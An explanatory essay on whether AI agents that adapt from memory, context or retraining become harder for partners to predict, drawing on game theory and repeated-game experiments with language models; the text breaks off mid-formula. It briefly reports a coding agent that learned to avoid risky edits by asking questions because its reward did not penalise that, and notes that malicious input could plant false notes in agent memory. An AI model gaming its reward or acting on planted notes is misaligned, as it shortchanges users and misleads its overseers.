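# Adaptability and predictability in AI agents that others must anticipate

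## Adaptive agents and the partners who must anticipate them

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps. It sends a message, places an order or edits a file, checks the result, then chooses its next action. Most agents today run on a large language model. An agent is adaptable to the extent that it changes its behaviour in response to experience to do better, and predictable to the extent that someone else can foresee what it will do. Developers usually want both, but they may not be able to have both, because an agent that learns from every encounter may behave slightly differently in the next one.

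Suppose a chain of bakeries buys its flour through an AI agent, and the mill sells through another. Every Monday the two agents agree on a price, a quantity and a delivery day, and each keeps notes on past deals. In March a delivery comes two days late, and the bakery's agent notes that it should order a fifth more than it needs. The mill's agent has been planning around steady orders and can't explain the jump. It notes that the bakery may be stockpiling ahead of a price rise, and quotes a higher price the next week. Each adjustment is sensible given what that agent has seen, but neither agent can read the other's notes, and by June each would struggle to predict what the other will do.

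The bakery is invented, but AI agents have already traded on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of its employees. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human stepped in once the bargaining began. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* also cites a Wharton report that found purchasing and IT use AI more often than any other corporate functions.

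Still, the party trying to anticipate an agent is usually a person. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed many more between April and November 2025. Of the deployed agents in the survey, 92.5 per cent served people rather than other software. From here on, a "partner" is any person or machine whose results depend on what the agent does, whether their interests agree or conflict, so the mill is the bakery's partner even when the two are haggling.

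### Three games, and what each player needs to know

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. Three small games cover most of the situations the bakery and the mill face. In each table, the first number is the bakery's payoff and the second is the mill's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side can cooperate or defect. Here the mill defects by shipping inferior flour, and the bakery by paying late.

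| | Mill cooperates | Mill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Bakery defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two meet only once, the bakery doesn't need to know anything about the mill. Defecting earns it 5 instead of 3 if the mill cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the mill defects. Either way, defecting is the bakery's best response, the choice that earns the most given what the other player does. The same is true for the mill. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others. Each side earns 1, though both would have earned 3 if they had cooperated.

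Weekly dealing changes this, because the mill can now react. The bakery's best choice depends on the mill's policy, the rule that maps what the mill has seen so far to what it does next. Suppose the mill cooperates until the bakery defects, then defects in every later round. If each round leads to another with probability *d*, steady cooperation earns the bakery 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting earns it 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *d* is one half or more. If the mill always cooperates or always defects, the bakery's best response is to defect every week.

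So the bakery has to know how the mill would respond to a defection that has not happened yet. A record of past deals may not help, because two years of unbroken cooperation look the same whether the mill would punish a late payment or tolerate it.

However, the bakery does not need much confidence that the mill will punish defection to make cooperation worth trying. Suppose the chance of another round is nine in ten, and the bakery is unsure whether it faces the punishing mill or one that always defects. Cooperating until the mill first defects earns 30 in total against the punishing mill and 9 against the defector. Defecting from the start earns 14 and 10. Cooperation therefore earns more on average as long as the chance of facing the punishing mill is above one in seventeen.

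The second game is pure coordination. The bakery can send staff to unload on Monday or Thursday, the mill can send the lorry on either day, and all that matters is that they pick the same day.

| | Mill: Monday | Mill: Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery: Monday | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bakery: Thursday | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both Monday and Thursday are equilibria, and the payoffs favour neither. The bakery needs to predict the mill's next action, and it should choose Monday if it thinks the mill is more likely than not to do so. It does not need to know why the mill prefers a day or how the mill would react to a missed delivery. Neither side has any reason to mislead the other, so a habitual partner is ideal.

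Hawk-dove comes from biology, where it models animals contesting food or territory. In the commercial version, two sides dispute an invoice worth 4. If one insists and the other gives way, the first takes everything. If both give way, they split the sum. If both insist, they go to court, where each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 6 in costs, for an average of −1.

| | Mill insists | Mill gives way |
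|---|---|---|
| Bakery insists | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| Bakery gives way | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Each side does best by doing the opposite of the other. The bakery should insist if it thinks the chance that the mill will insist is below two in three, and otherwise give way. As with the delivery day, the bakery needs to foresee the mill's next action, but the mill now has good reason to look stubborn whether or not it is. An agent that has learned to give way whenever it meets resistance is easy to predict and will do badly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that owners can choose the preferences of the agents they send to bargain much more freely than they could choose those of a human negotiator. They warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from making a deal. Hawk-dove also has an equilibrium in which each side insists at random two-thirds of the time, so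 neither side can foresee the other's move.

### Four ways an agent changes after release

A fixed policy can still produce changing behaviour. The punishing mill follows one rule, but what it does next week depends on what the bakery did this week. This matters for language models because two of the ways they adapt leave the model unchanged and two replace it.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its input, without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. The input may include instructions, the conversation so far or the results of earlier steps. Every agent that runs on a language model adapts this way to some degree. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Memory Curse* how large the effect can be. They had copies of the same model play repeated games against each other for up to 500 rounds, varying only how many past rounds the players could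 see. In a prisoner's dilemma (with different payoffs from those above), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6 per cent when it saw eighty.

Stored memory carries this effect from one session to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, an agent on the company's hosted service starts each session with a blank context unless its developer attaches a memory store, a collection of text files that the agent can read and edit as it works. Bhat (2026), in *Build agents that remember your users*, compares the store to a notebook for each customer. The developer can inspect and correct the notes, and every edit leaves a permanent record, but the customer or supplier on the other side can't see either. A hostile one might still be able to add to the notes, since Anthropic warns that malicious text in the agent's input could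 plant a note that the agent would rely on in later sessions.

An agent's notes also drift from the events they record. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) follows the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat and pursue set goals. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it grows too long. This process tends to keep conclusions but drop doubts, so a later session may treat a problem marked "resolved" as settled when the earlier session had only half checked it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature called dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, reorganises the notes and pools lessons across agents. With something like this in place, the bakery's agent could change how it treats the mill because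 of what a different agent learned from a different supplier. Vendors now sell memory as a standard part of an agent, though in May 2026 memory was still in public beta and dreaming in research preview.

Weight updates change the model itself. Developers often make them by reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. When two such learners meet, each one's rewards depend on a partner that is changing too. The clearest case in a deployed product is Composer, the coding agent in Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions,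 because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. Until then, a programmer used to Composer making such edits would have been asked questions instead.

Cursor is an exception. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used models exactly as the vendor supplied them. Five had fine-tuned a model on their own examples, at least for some clients, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. This is mostly occasional tuning, far from continual learning. Teams complained that they had to repeat it, at some expense, whenever the underlying model changed. Fine-tuning is also becoming less available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

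Replacement by a new version is much more common and affects nearly everyone who rents a model. Seventeen of the 20 teams ran closed models, which they can use only as long as the vendor keeps them running. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*. It shut down Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, two months after the announcement, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the successor. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models and will shut down its August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. A new version can also remove controls. Anthropic has dropped the temperature setting, which let developers make a model's output less random, from the latest version of its programming interface.

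Pan and colleagues found that model upgrades could break working agents, and that some teams therefore kept old models running beside new ones. An agent's partners may not notice a change of model. In two of the four parallel markets that Anthropic ran, each employee was randomly assigned either the larger Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as a representative. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did, yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Opus and Haiku differ in size, so a swap between successive versions might matter less. In any case, the retirement notice for a model goes to the developer, so the mill would learn of the bakery's new model, if at all, from the way the agent bargained.

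### The argument that adaptability costs cooperation

These changes suggest an argument in four steps:

1. Adaptation makes an agent's behaviour depend more on its history.
2. Partners lack that history, or cannot compute its effect, so they predict the agent worse.
3. Cooperation needs prediction.
4. So adaptability costs cooperation.

Every step in the bakery's case looks plausible. The bakery's agent placed the buffer order because of a private note about a late lorry. The mill's agent never saw the note, and might not have predicted its effect even if it had, because predicting what a language model will do with a page of notes generally requires running the model, and each run gives only one sample of what it might do. When Liu and colleagues had Llama-4-Scout play a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a common pot, its average cooperation fell from 82.6 to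 45.8 per cent as the visible history grew from two rounds to eighty, and the standard deviation across repeated runs rose from 0.2 to 24 percentage points. The mill's forecast failed, it raised its price to protect itself, and both sides ended up worse off than if the bakery's agent had kept placing the same order every week.

Each step of this argument has a serious reply. An agent can adapt without its conduct depending closely on the past. In 10 of the 28 pairings of model and game that Liu and colleagues tested, cooperation held at 95 per cent or more as the visible history grew to eighty rounds. A partner who lacks the history may still be able to read the agent's rule. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz that programs able to condition on each other's code can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation may also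 need very little prediction, as the one-in-seventeen threshold suggests, and in hawk-dove a partner who predicts too well can take the whole prize. Even an agent that adaptation has made harder to predict may cooperate more than one that cannot respond at all. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 2.7 per cent of rounds when it saw no history and in every round once it could see the previous one.

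## What it means to be predictable or adaptable

How predictable an agent is depends on who is observing it and what they are trying to predict, so two people can disagree about it without either being wrong. Suppose an agent orders flour from a mill for a bakery. The bakery's owner can read the agent's notes, so she expects a bigger order after a late delivery, but the order surprises the mill's owner, who can't read them. Neither could predict the exact wording of the agent's next message.

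### An agent, an observer and a question

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts this into a formula. Let X be the answer to the question, *h* what the observer knows, and F the set of forecasting methods the observer can afford. A method *q* gives each possible answer a probability, and a score S measures how far those probabilities were from what happened. Then:

unpredictability = min over *q* in F of E[ S( *q*(X | *h*), X ) ]

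This is the average error of the best forecasting method the observer can use. The paper is mostly about predicting whether a system's output will be correct or safe, and *PredictaBoard* (2025) covers the same question for language models, but X can also be the agent's next action.

The paper's main example is six self-driving systems that perform equally well on average. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger needs only one fact about the trip to forecast how either will do. For two others, the passenger needs to know both the road and the weather. No simple function of road and weather predicts how the last two will do.

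Some error will remain whatever the observer does. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time still has an average squared error of 0.21. Other error comes from the observer's limits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines "time-bounded entropy" as the part of some data that stays random to an observer with a fixed amount of computing time. If the mill's agent chose delivery days with a pseudorandom number generator, anyone with the code and the starting number could list every delivery for the next decade, while everyone else could only guess.

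### Actions, rules and joint outcomes

Action predictability is how well an observer can foresee the agent's next actions. Rule predictability is how well an observer can foresee how the agent would respond to each possible history, including ones that may never occur. The delivery-day game requires only action predictability, but a bakery wondering whether it could pay late without consequences needs to know the mill's rule.

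An observer may be able to predict an agent's next action without knowing how the agent would respond to a different move. Suppose the mill thinks the bakery is equally likely to always cooperate or to play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. If both have always cooperated, the mill can be certain that the bakery will cooperate next week. But if the mill defects once, it can give only even odds on how the bakery will reply.

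Partners often also care about the combined result of everyone's choices. If the bakery always sends staff on Monday and the mill tosses a coin to choose its day, the bakery is perfectly predictable, but the chance that the lorry finds anyone there is still one half. If both instead follow a haulage calendar that lists a random day each week, nobody can foresee the day, but they will always meet.

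### Consistency, reliability, transparency and trust

A consistent agent does the same thing in every encounter of the same kind. A mill that alternates between Monday and Thursday is inconsistent, but anyone who has spotted the pattern can predict it perfectly.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency in 15 models by running each task five times. An agent that succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)², which gives 1 for always succeeding or always failing, 0 for succeeding half the time, and 0.36 for succeeding on four attempts out of five. Every model scored low, even with randomness set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to use similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, so it would be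 easier to predict which tools an agent will use than what it will do next.

An agent can be predictable without doing its job reliably. As *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out, a system that always produces the worst possible outcome is perfectly predictable. Rabanser and colleagues count predictability as one part of reliability, but they use the word more narrowly, to mean that an agent's stated confidence matches its success. An agent that claimed 50 per cent confidence in everything and succeeded half the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its user couldn't tell which tasks it would fail. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also check whether confidence is higher on the tasks the agent gets right.

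Transparency concerns what an observer can find out about an agent's goals or workings. In robotics it often means how soon a robot's movements reveal its goal, which researchers also call legibility. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes legibility from predictability using the example of a robot crossing a grid. The observer may know exactly where the robot is heading but not which of several equally short routes it will take. If the robot's first step leaves only one way to finish, the rest of its path becomes predictable. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines legibility as the probability that the observer assigns to the robot's true goal after seeing part of its path, and predictability as the probability assigned to the rest of the path. Likewise, even if the bakery published its agent's instructions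 and all of the agent's notes, the mill might still be unable to work out next week's order.

Trustworthiness is also different from predictability. A mill that ships inferior flour every week is very predictable, but nobody should trust it. Another mill might never ship a bad sack but have deliveries that are hard to predict because they depend on when a lorry is free.

### Four agents and a coin-tossing partner

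When the question has a few possible answers, the usual measure is entropy. The entropy of an agent's next action A, given the observer's information I, is:

H(A | I) = −Σ *p*(*i*) Σ *p*(*a* | *i*) log₂ *p*(*a* | *i*)

The outer sum runs over everything the observer might have seen, and the inner sum runs over the agent's possible actions. The entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely actions, and 0 when the observer can always predict the action.

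Suppose the bakery and the mill have agreed on Monday deliveries, so choosing Monday counts as cooperating, but the mill actually picks Monday or Thursday by tossing a fair coin. The bakery could use any of four agents. The first always cooperates and the second tosses its own coin. Tit-for-tat copies the mill's choice from the week before. The learner estimates the mill's habits from the last three weeks and plays its best response, which in this game means picking the day that the mill chose at least twice. The observer knows which agent it is watching, and lacks only the history. Once the game has been going for a few weeks, the entropies in bits are:

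| Agent | No history | Saw the last round | Saw the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

To someone with no history, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a coin. One round is enough to tell them apart.

The learner's 0.5 is an average over two cases that occur equally often. If both sides chose Monday last week, the learner is certain to choose Monday again, because at least one of the two earlier weeks it still remembers must also have been a Monday. If the mill chose Monday and the learner chose Thursday, the learner's next choice is equally likely to be either day.

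Predicting the learner therefore takes a longer record, but the learner adds no noise. More memory can even help an observer who saw only the last round. If the learner remembered 21 weeks, that observer would face 0.34 bits of uncertainty, because the learner would change its choice less often, though the observer would need all 21 weeks to be certain. The learner is also easier to predict than tit-for-tat when its partner is slightly erratic. If the mill chose Monday nine weeks in ten, an observer with no history would face 0.47 bits of uncertainty with tit-for-tat, which copies every lapse, and 0.18 bits with the three-week learner, which ignores isolated lapses.

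The scores also depend on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that estimated only how often the mill cooperates would defect every week whatever it saw, and would score 0 in every column.

For behaviour over a long stretch, the corresponding measure is the entropy rate, the average amount of new information per step once the observer has seen all the earlier steps:

*h* = lim (1/T) H(X₁, …, X_T) as T grows

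The mill that alternates between Monday and Thursday has an entropy of 1 bit for someone who drops in on a random week, but an entropy rate of 0. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) penalise a high entropy rate in training to make agents easier to anticipate. They compute the rate over the sequence of situations an agent passes through, so it depends partly on the agent's surroundings. For example, tit-for-tat's choices have an entropy rate of 1 bit a week when it is paired with a coin-tossing mill and 0 when it is paired with a steady one.

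### When the answer is a quantity

The mill also wants to know how many sacks the bakery will order, and for quantities variance is more useful than entropy. Behavioural ecologists, who have found that individual animals differ in how erratic they are, split behaviour into parts. In the scheme that Hertel, Niemelä and colleagues (2020), in *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data*, set out, the behaviour *y* of individual *i* at time *t* is:

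*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*x*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

Here *a* is the individual's typical level, *b* is how strongly it responds to some condition *x*, and *e* is what is left over. The ecologists call *b* plasticity, and they call an individual predictable if the variance of *e* is small. By this definition, responding to conditions doesn't make an individual less predictable.

Suppose the bakery's agent orders 100 sacks after a punctual delivery and 120 after a late one, and half of all deliveries are late. Other causes also move the order, with a standard deviation of 5 sacks. The total variance is then 125, of which the response to lateness accounts for 100 and the residual for 25. A mill that knows only the average order will typically be off by about 11 sacks, while one that knows the rule and whether its delivery was late will typically be off by about 5.

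The share of variance that a forecast predicts is:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *ŷ* is the forecast and *ȳ* the actual average. The honest test uses held-out cases, weeks that played no part in building the forecast. The informed mill's R² is 0.8 as long as the agent keeps its rule. But suppose a new version of the agent ignores late deliveries and always orders about 100. The old forecast now overshoots by 20 sacks in half the weeks, and R² falls to −8, far worse than simply guessing the new average. Someone who checked the forecast only against last year's orders would still think it was excellent.

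### Measuring adaptability

An agent's adaptability also depends on the kind of change it faces. It may adjust quickly to a new supplier but very poorly to a new currency. In *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) therefore define adaptability relative to a specified change and a permitted response. The agent might have to cope as it is, or it might be allowed to use the history in its input, update its weights, or train again from scratch. They note that success after full retraining is not evidence that the original agent was adaptable.

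Changing in response to experience and doing better as a result are separate things, and some measures capture only one. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure how far an agent's observations influence its actions. For one agent with one partner, the case that *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) also studies, their plasticity is a sum over time steps:

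plasticity = Σ I( O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁ ; Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁ )

Each term is the information that the agent's past observations O provide about its next action A, beyond what its past actions already provide. With the coin-tossing mill, the agent that always cooperates and the coin-flipper both score 0. Tit-for-tat scores 1 bit a week, and the learner scores somewhat less because its earlier choices partly reveal its next one. The higher scores don't help the bakery, because all four agents meet the lorry half the time.

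Other measures use only results. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) changes the task without warning and records how far performance falls before the agent adapts, how well the agent does after one more attempt, how long its performance takes to settle, and at what level.

Partners who may or may not cooperate require something else, because an agent can look good by being suited to one sort of partner. Pedersen and Crandall, in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (2026), score an agent separately with each sort and keep the lower result:

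competitive score = (U_d − U_min) / (U_d* − U_min)

cooperative score = (U_c − *v*) / (U_c* − *v*)

adaptability = the smaller of the two

U_d is the agent's average reward with uncooperative partners, U_d* is the most it could have earned with them, and U_min is the least it could earn. U_c is its average reward with cooperative partners, U_c* is what it would earn if everyone cooperated, and *v* is what it can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

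Pedersen and Crandall trained agents to choose among ready-made strategies in three games. One was a stag hunt, in which three hunters can catch a stag together for 20 points each, or any one of them can catch a hare alone for 10. They trained 90 models on this game with a standard exploration method. In every test, 41 of the models went for the hare and 49 went for the stag, regardless of what the other hunters did. Such models look moderately good with both kinds of partner when their results are averaged, but each model fails with one kind. Models trained with the standard method had a mean adaptability of 0.19 across the three games. A method that explored entirely at random before exploiting what it had learned raised this to 0.42. Seven human players scored 0.05 in the stag hunt, mostly because they kept going for the stag, though they were few and had no practice beforehand.

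The score rewards responding well, whether or not the agent learns anything. In the same researchers' prisoner's dilemma, plain tit-for-tat would lose out to a constant defector only in the first of 30 rounds and would cooperate fully with cooperative partners. By their formulas, it would score about 0.97, while their best trained agent averaged 0.52.

### What a fixed policy can cost

Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, consider an AI agent that must help a user without knowing the user's type, meaning their preferences and habits. An agent with a fixed policy does not adapt to the user, because its actions depend only on the current situation and not on what the user did earlier. They prove that the best performance such an agent can guarantee can be arbitrarily worse than the best it could achieve if it knew the user's type.

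For example, a customer might always want the same loaf, either rye or white, with the right one worth *r* a day. An assistant with a fixed policy must choose rye with the same probability every day. The safest probability is one half, which loses *r*/2 a day on average with either type of customer, for as long as the arrangement lasts. An assistant that noticed which loaf the customer reached for on the first day would lose nothing after that.

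Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, tested the idea on a five-by-five grid with two kinds of fruit, each of which a simulated user might like or dislike. The agent had to help gather fruit without bumping into the user. The best fixed policies avoided both kinds of fruit as a precaution, so they didn't help even the users who wanted fruit. Agents that inferred the user's tastes from the user's movements did much better in the worst case across 441 types of user.

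The proof shows that some such situations exist, but it doesn't show that fixed policies usually do badly. More importantly for the bakery and the mill, the simulated users planned their routes as if the agent weren't there. Because they never had to anticipate it, the experiment could measure the benefits of adapting but not any disadvantages it might have for a partner.

### Which kind of predictability adaptation threatens

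Abel and colleagues' measure makes part of that cost exact. By the definition of information, each term in their sum is a difference between two entropies:

H(Aₜ | past actions) − H(Aₜ | past actions and past observations)

Plasticity is the difference in uncertainty about an agent's actions between an observer who has seen only what the agent did and one who has also seen everything the agent saw. An agent whose observations influence its actions must therefore be harder to predict for anyone who missed those observations, however it is designed. The first step of the argument that adaptability makes cooperation harder is true by definition, and so is the second for partners who lack the history of what the agent saw.

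How much this matters depends on what the agent reacts to. Tit-for-tat reacts only to the mill's own conduct, which the mill already knows, but the buffer order came from a private note.

Adaptation need not harm rule predictability. Abel and colleagues prove that a deterministic agent can have positive plasticity, and tit-for-tat is an example whose rule fits in one sentence. The adaptive agents in the fruit experiment also followed rules fixed before they met the user, and only their estimates of the user changed. In-context learning also keeps the rule fixed, because it doesn't change the weights, but a partner may need to run the model to benefit from this. Weight updates and new versions do change how an agent responds to a given history, so what a partner learned from carefully studying the old agent can mislead them.

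The joint outcome may even become easier to foresee. If the mill permanently moved its deliveries to Thursday, the agent that always cooperates would miss every lorry, while the learner would meet every lorry from the third week on.

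## Does learning from context make language-model agents harder to predict?

How much adaptability makes an agent harder to predict depends on how strongly the agent reacts to what it sees and on who else saw the same information. Experiments can measure both, and most of the evidence for language models comes from repeated games.

### Eighty rounds of history

Liu and colleagues tested this most directly by varying how many past rounds the agents could see: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. The experiment covered seven open models and four games, with two or three copies of the same model in each game. After every round there was a 99 per cent chance of another. The agents were told this and instructed to maximise their total payoff in the long run.

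One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players each hold one point and can keep it or put it in a pot. The pot grows by half and is split equally among all three, so a player who contributes a point gets only half of it back. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and whoever made the lower claim also takes 2 points from the other. Claiming 5 counts as cooperating. In the trust game, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, but one of the players can get 20 by defecting while the other cooperates.

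Seeing one past round made the seven models much more alike in the prisoner's dilemma. With no history, their cooperation rates ranged from 2.7 to 81.7 per cent, so a partner would have needed to know which model it was facing to predict its choices. With one past round visible, every model cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time.

As the history visible to the models grew from two rounds to eighty, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game. The fall depended on the game as much as on the model. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma with either length of history, but in the trust game its cooperation rate dropped from 92.7 to 7.3 per cent with the longer one. A partner who had seen it play only the prisoner's dilemma would have had no reason to expect that drop.

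### Less cooperation can mean less uncertainty

Liu and colleagues also argue that long histories make behaviour unstable from one run to the next, as happened with Llama-4-Scout in the public goods game, but their full results are more mixed. Of the 18 pairings in which cooperation fell, 10 had a larger spread across runs with eighty visible rounds than with two, and 8 had a smaller one.

Spread across runs is also only part of what a partner has to deal with. If an observer knows only an agent's average cooperation rate, the entropy of the agent's next choice is highest when that rate is 50 per cent, so an agent that has almost stopped cooperating is easy to predict. The table applies this to five of the 18 pairings and gives the standard deviation across runs after each rate.

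| Model and game | Cooperation, 2 rounds visible (%) | Cooperation, 80 rounds visible (%) | Entropy, 2 rounds (bits) | Entropy, 80 rounds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1 ± 1.8 | 20.6 ± 15.1 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 45.8 ± 24.0 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7 ± 2.1 | 7.3 ± 4.7 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, public goods | 43.5 ± 0.8 | 5.2 ± 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
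| Llama-4-Scout, trust game | 45.0 ± 1.0 | 2.2 ± 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

Across all 18 cases where longer memory hurt cooperation, the entropy rose in seven, fell in ten and stayed the same in one. So in most of them, the agent's next choice became no harder to guess. With eighty rounds visible, for example, Llama-4-Scout was very uncooperative in the trust game, but its choices were very predictable.

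The least predictable agents were often those with an intermediate amount of memory. In the traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 88.9 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 8.0 per cent when it could see eighty, and in both cases its runs differed by less than a percentage point. When it could see five rounds, it cooperated 50.2 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 36.9 points across runs. If a developer extends an agent's memory in small steps, the agent might become unpredictable before it settles into a different stable behaviour.

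### What in the record changes the behaviour

A long record could affect a model's behaviour because its length confuses the model or because of what it contains. Liu and colleagues separated these explanations by falsifying the record in the trust game. They kept eighty rounds visible but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rose from 2.2 to 87.9 per cent, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 6.9 to 97.4. The effect varied a lot between models, as GPT-OSS-20B recovered only to 36.3 per cent and Mistral-7B rose only from 34.8 to 45.4. With forty real rounds and forty invented ones, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation was only 11.6 per cent.

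This is good evidence for the first step of the argument that adaptability reduces cooperation, since the same model, in the same game, behaved in nearly opposite ways depending on the history it was given. It does not show how a partner could repair a bad relationship, because the invented rounds were the oldest in the record and a partner trying to make amends can only add new ones.

The effect also depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, as agents had to do in the main experiment. When the researchers asked for the move alone, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game with eighty rounds visible, compared with 6.9 per cent when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lets a model list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. However, Mistral-7B was less steady without the reasoning. When it reasoned,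 its cooperation in the trust game stayed between 34 and 41 per cent at every history length of two or more rounds, and its runs hardly differed. Without reasoning, it cooperated 2.9 per cent of the time with five visible rounds and 72.8 per cent with forty, and the standard deviation across runs with forty was 38.5 points. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma collapsed with or without written reasoning.

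Across the whole study, models that kept cooperating used more words about the future, such as "long-term" and "reputation", and fewer about risk and betrayal. For the third test, the researchers therefore fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent in that game and from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which it hadn't trained on. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the move that followed, but 98 per cent of the reasoning in that style ended in cooperation. Mistral-7B may therefore have learned mostly to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

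After the fine-tuning, a longer record of past rounds no longer disrupted the model's behaviour, at least in three of the games. In the traveller's dilemma with twenty rounds visible, the fine-tuned model cooperated 74.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 45.2 points. It cooperated in most runs, but a minority fell into a race to undercut. Before the fine-tuning, it had cooperated 18.8 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The fine-tuning therefore made the model much more cooperative on average but much harder to predict in any single run.

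An agent's behaviour can also depend on how much its partner remembers. When Liu and colleagues paired a Llama-4-Scout agent that saw two rounds with one that saw eighty, the first cooperated 32.3 per cent of the time in the trust game and the second 4.2 per cent. The short-memory agent would have cooperated about 45 per cent of the time with a partner like itself. In the public goods game, mixing memory lengths made the same model more cooperative. Mixed groups of three cooperated about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82.6 per cent when every agent had a short memory and 45.8 per cent when every agent had a long one. Someone who had measured each kind of agent separately would probably have predicted a rate between those two for a mixed group.

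These results come from only three runs for most settings, which is very few for estimating a spread. The models are open, modest in size and well behind today's best, and copies of one model may develop shared patterns of behavior that a market with different models would disrupt. Most importantly, the study included no forecasts. Cooperation rates and their spread put limits on how well an observer with little information could predict the agents' behavior, but an observer who had followed the game from the start might have predicted it far better.

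### Steady inside a relationship, different between relationships

There is a good case that memory makes an agent easier for its partner to predict, because a long record changes slowly. If an agent can see eighty rounds, one more round replaces about one per cent of its evidence, so it will probably act as it did before.

Liu and colleagues describe this pattern. They think that a chance defection early on can trigger retaliation, which stays in the visible record and invites more, until play is rigid within each run but differs between runs. The clearest instance is GPT-OSS-120B in the traveller's dilemma with forty rounds visible. It cooperated 34.2 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points over three runs. That spread is possible only if it cooperated almost throughout one run and hardly at all in the other two.

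Entropy puts a figure on the difference between a newcomer and an established partner:

H(A) = H(A | R) + I(A ; R)

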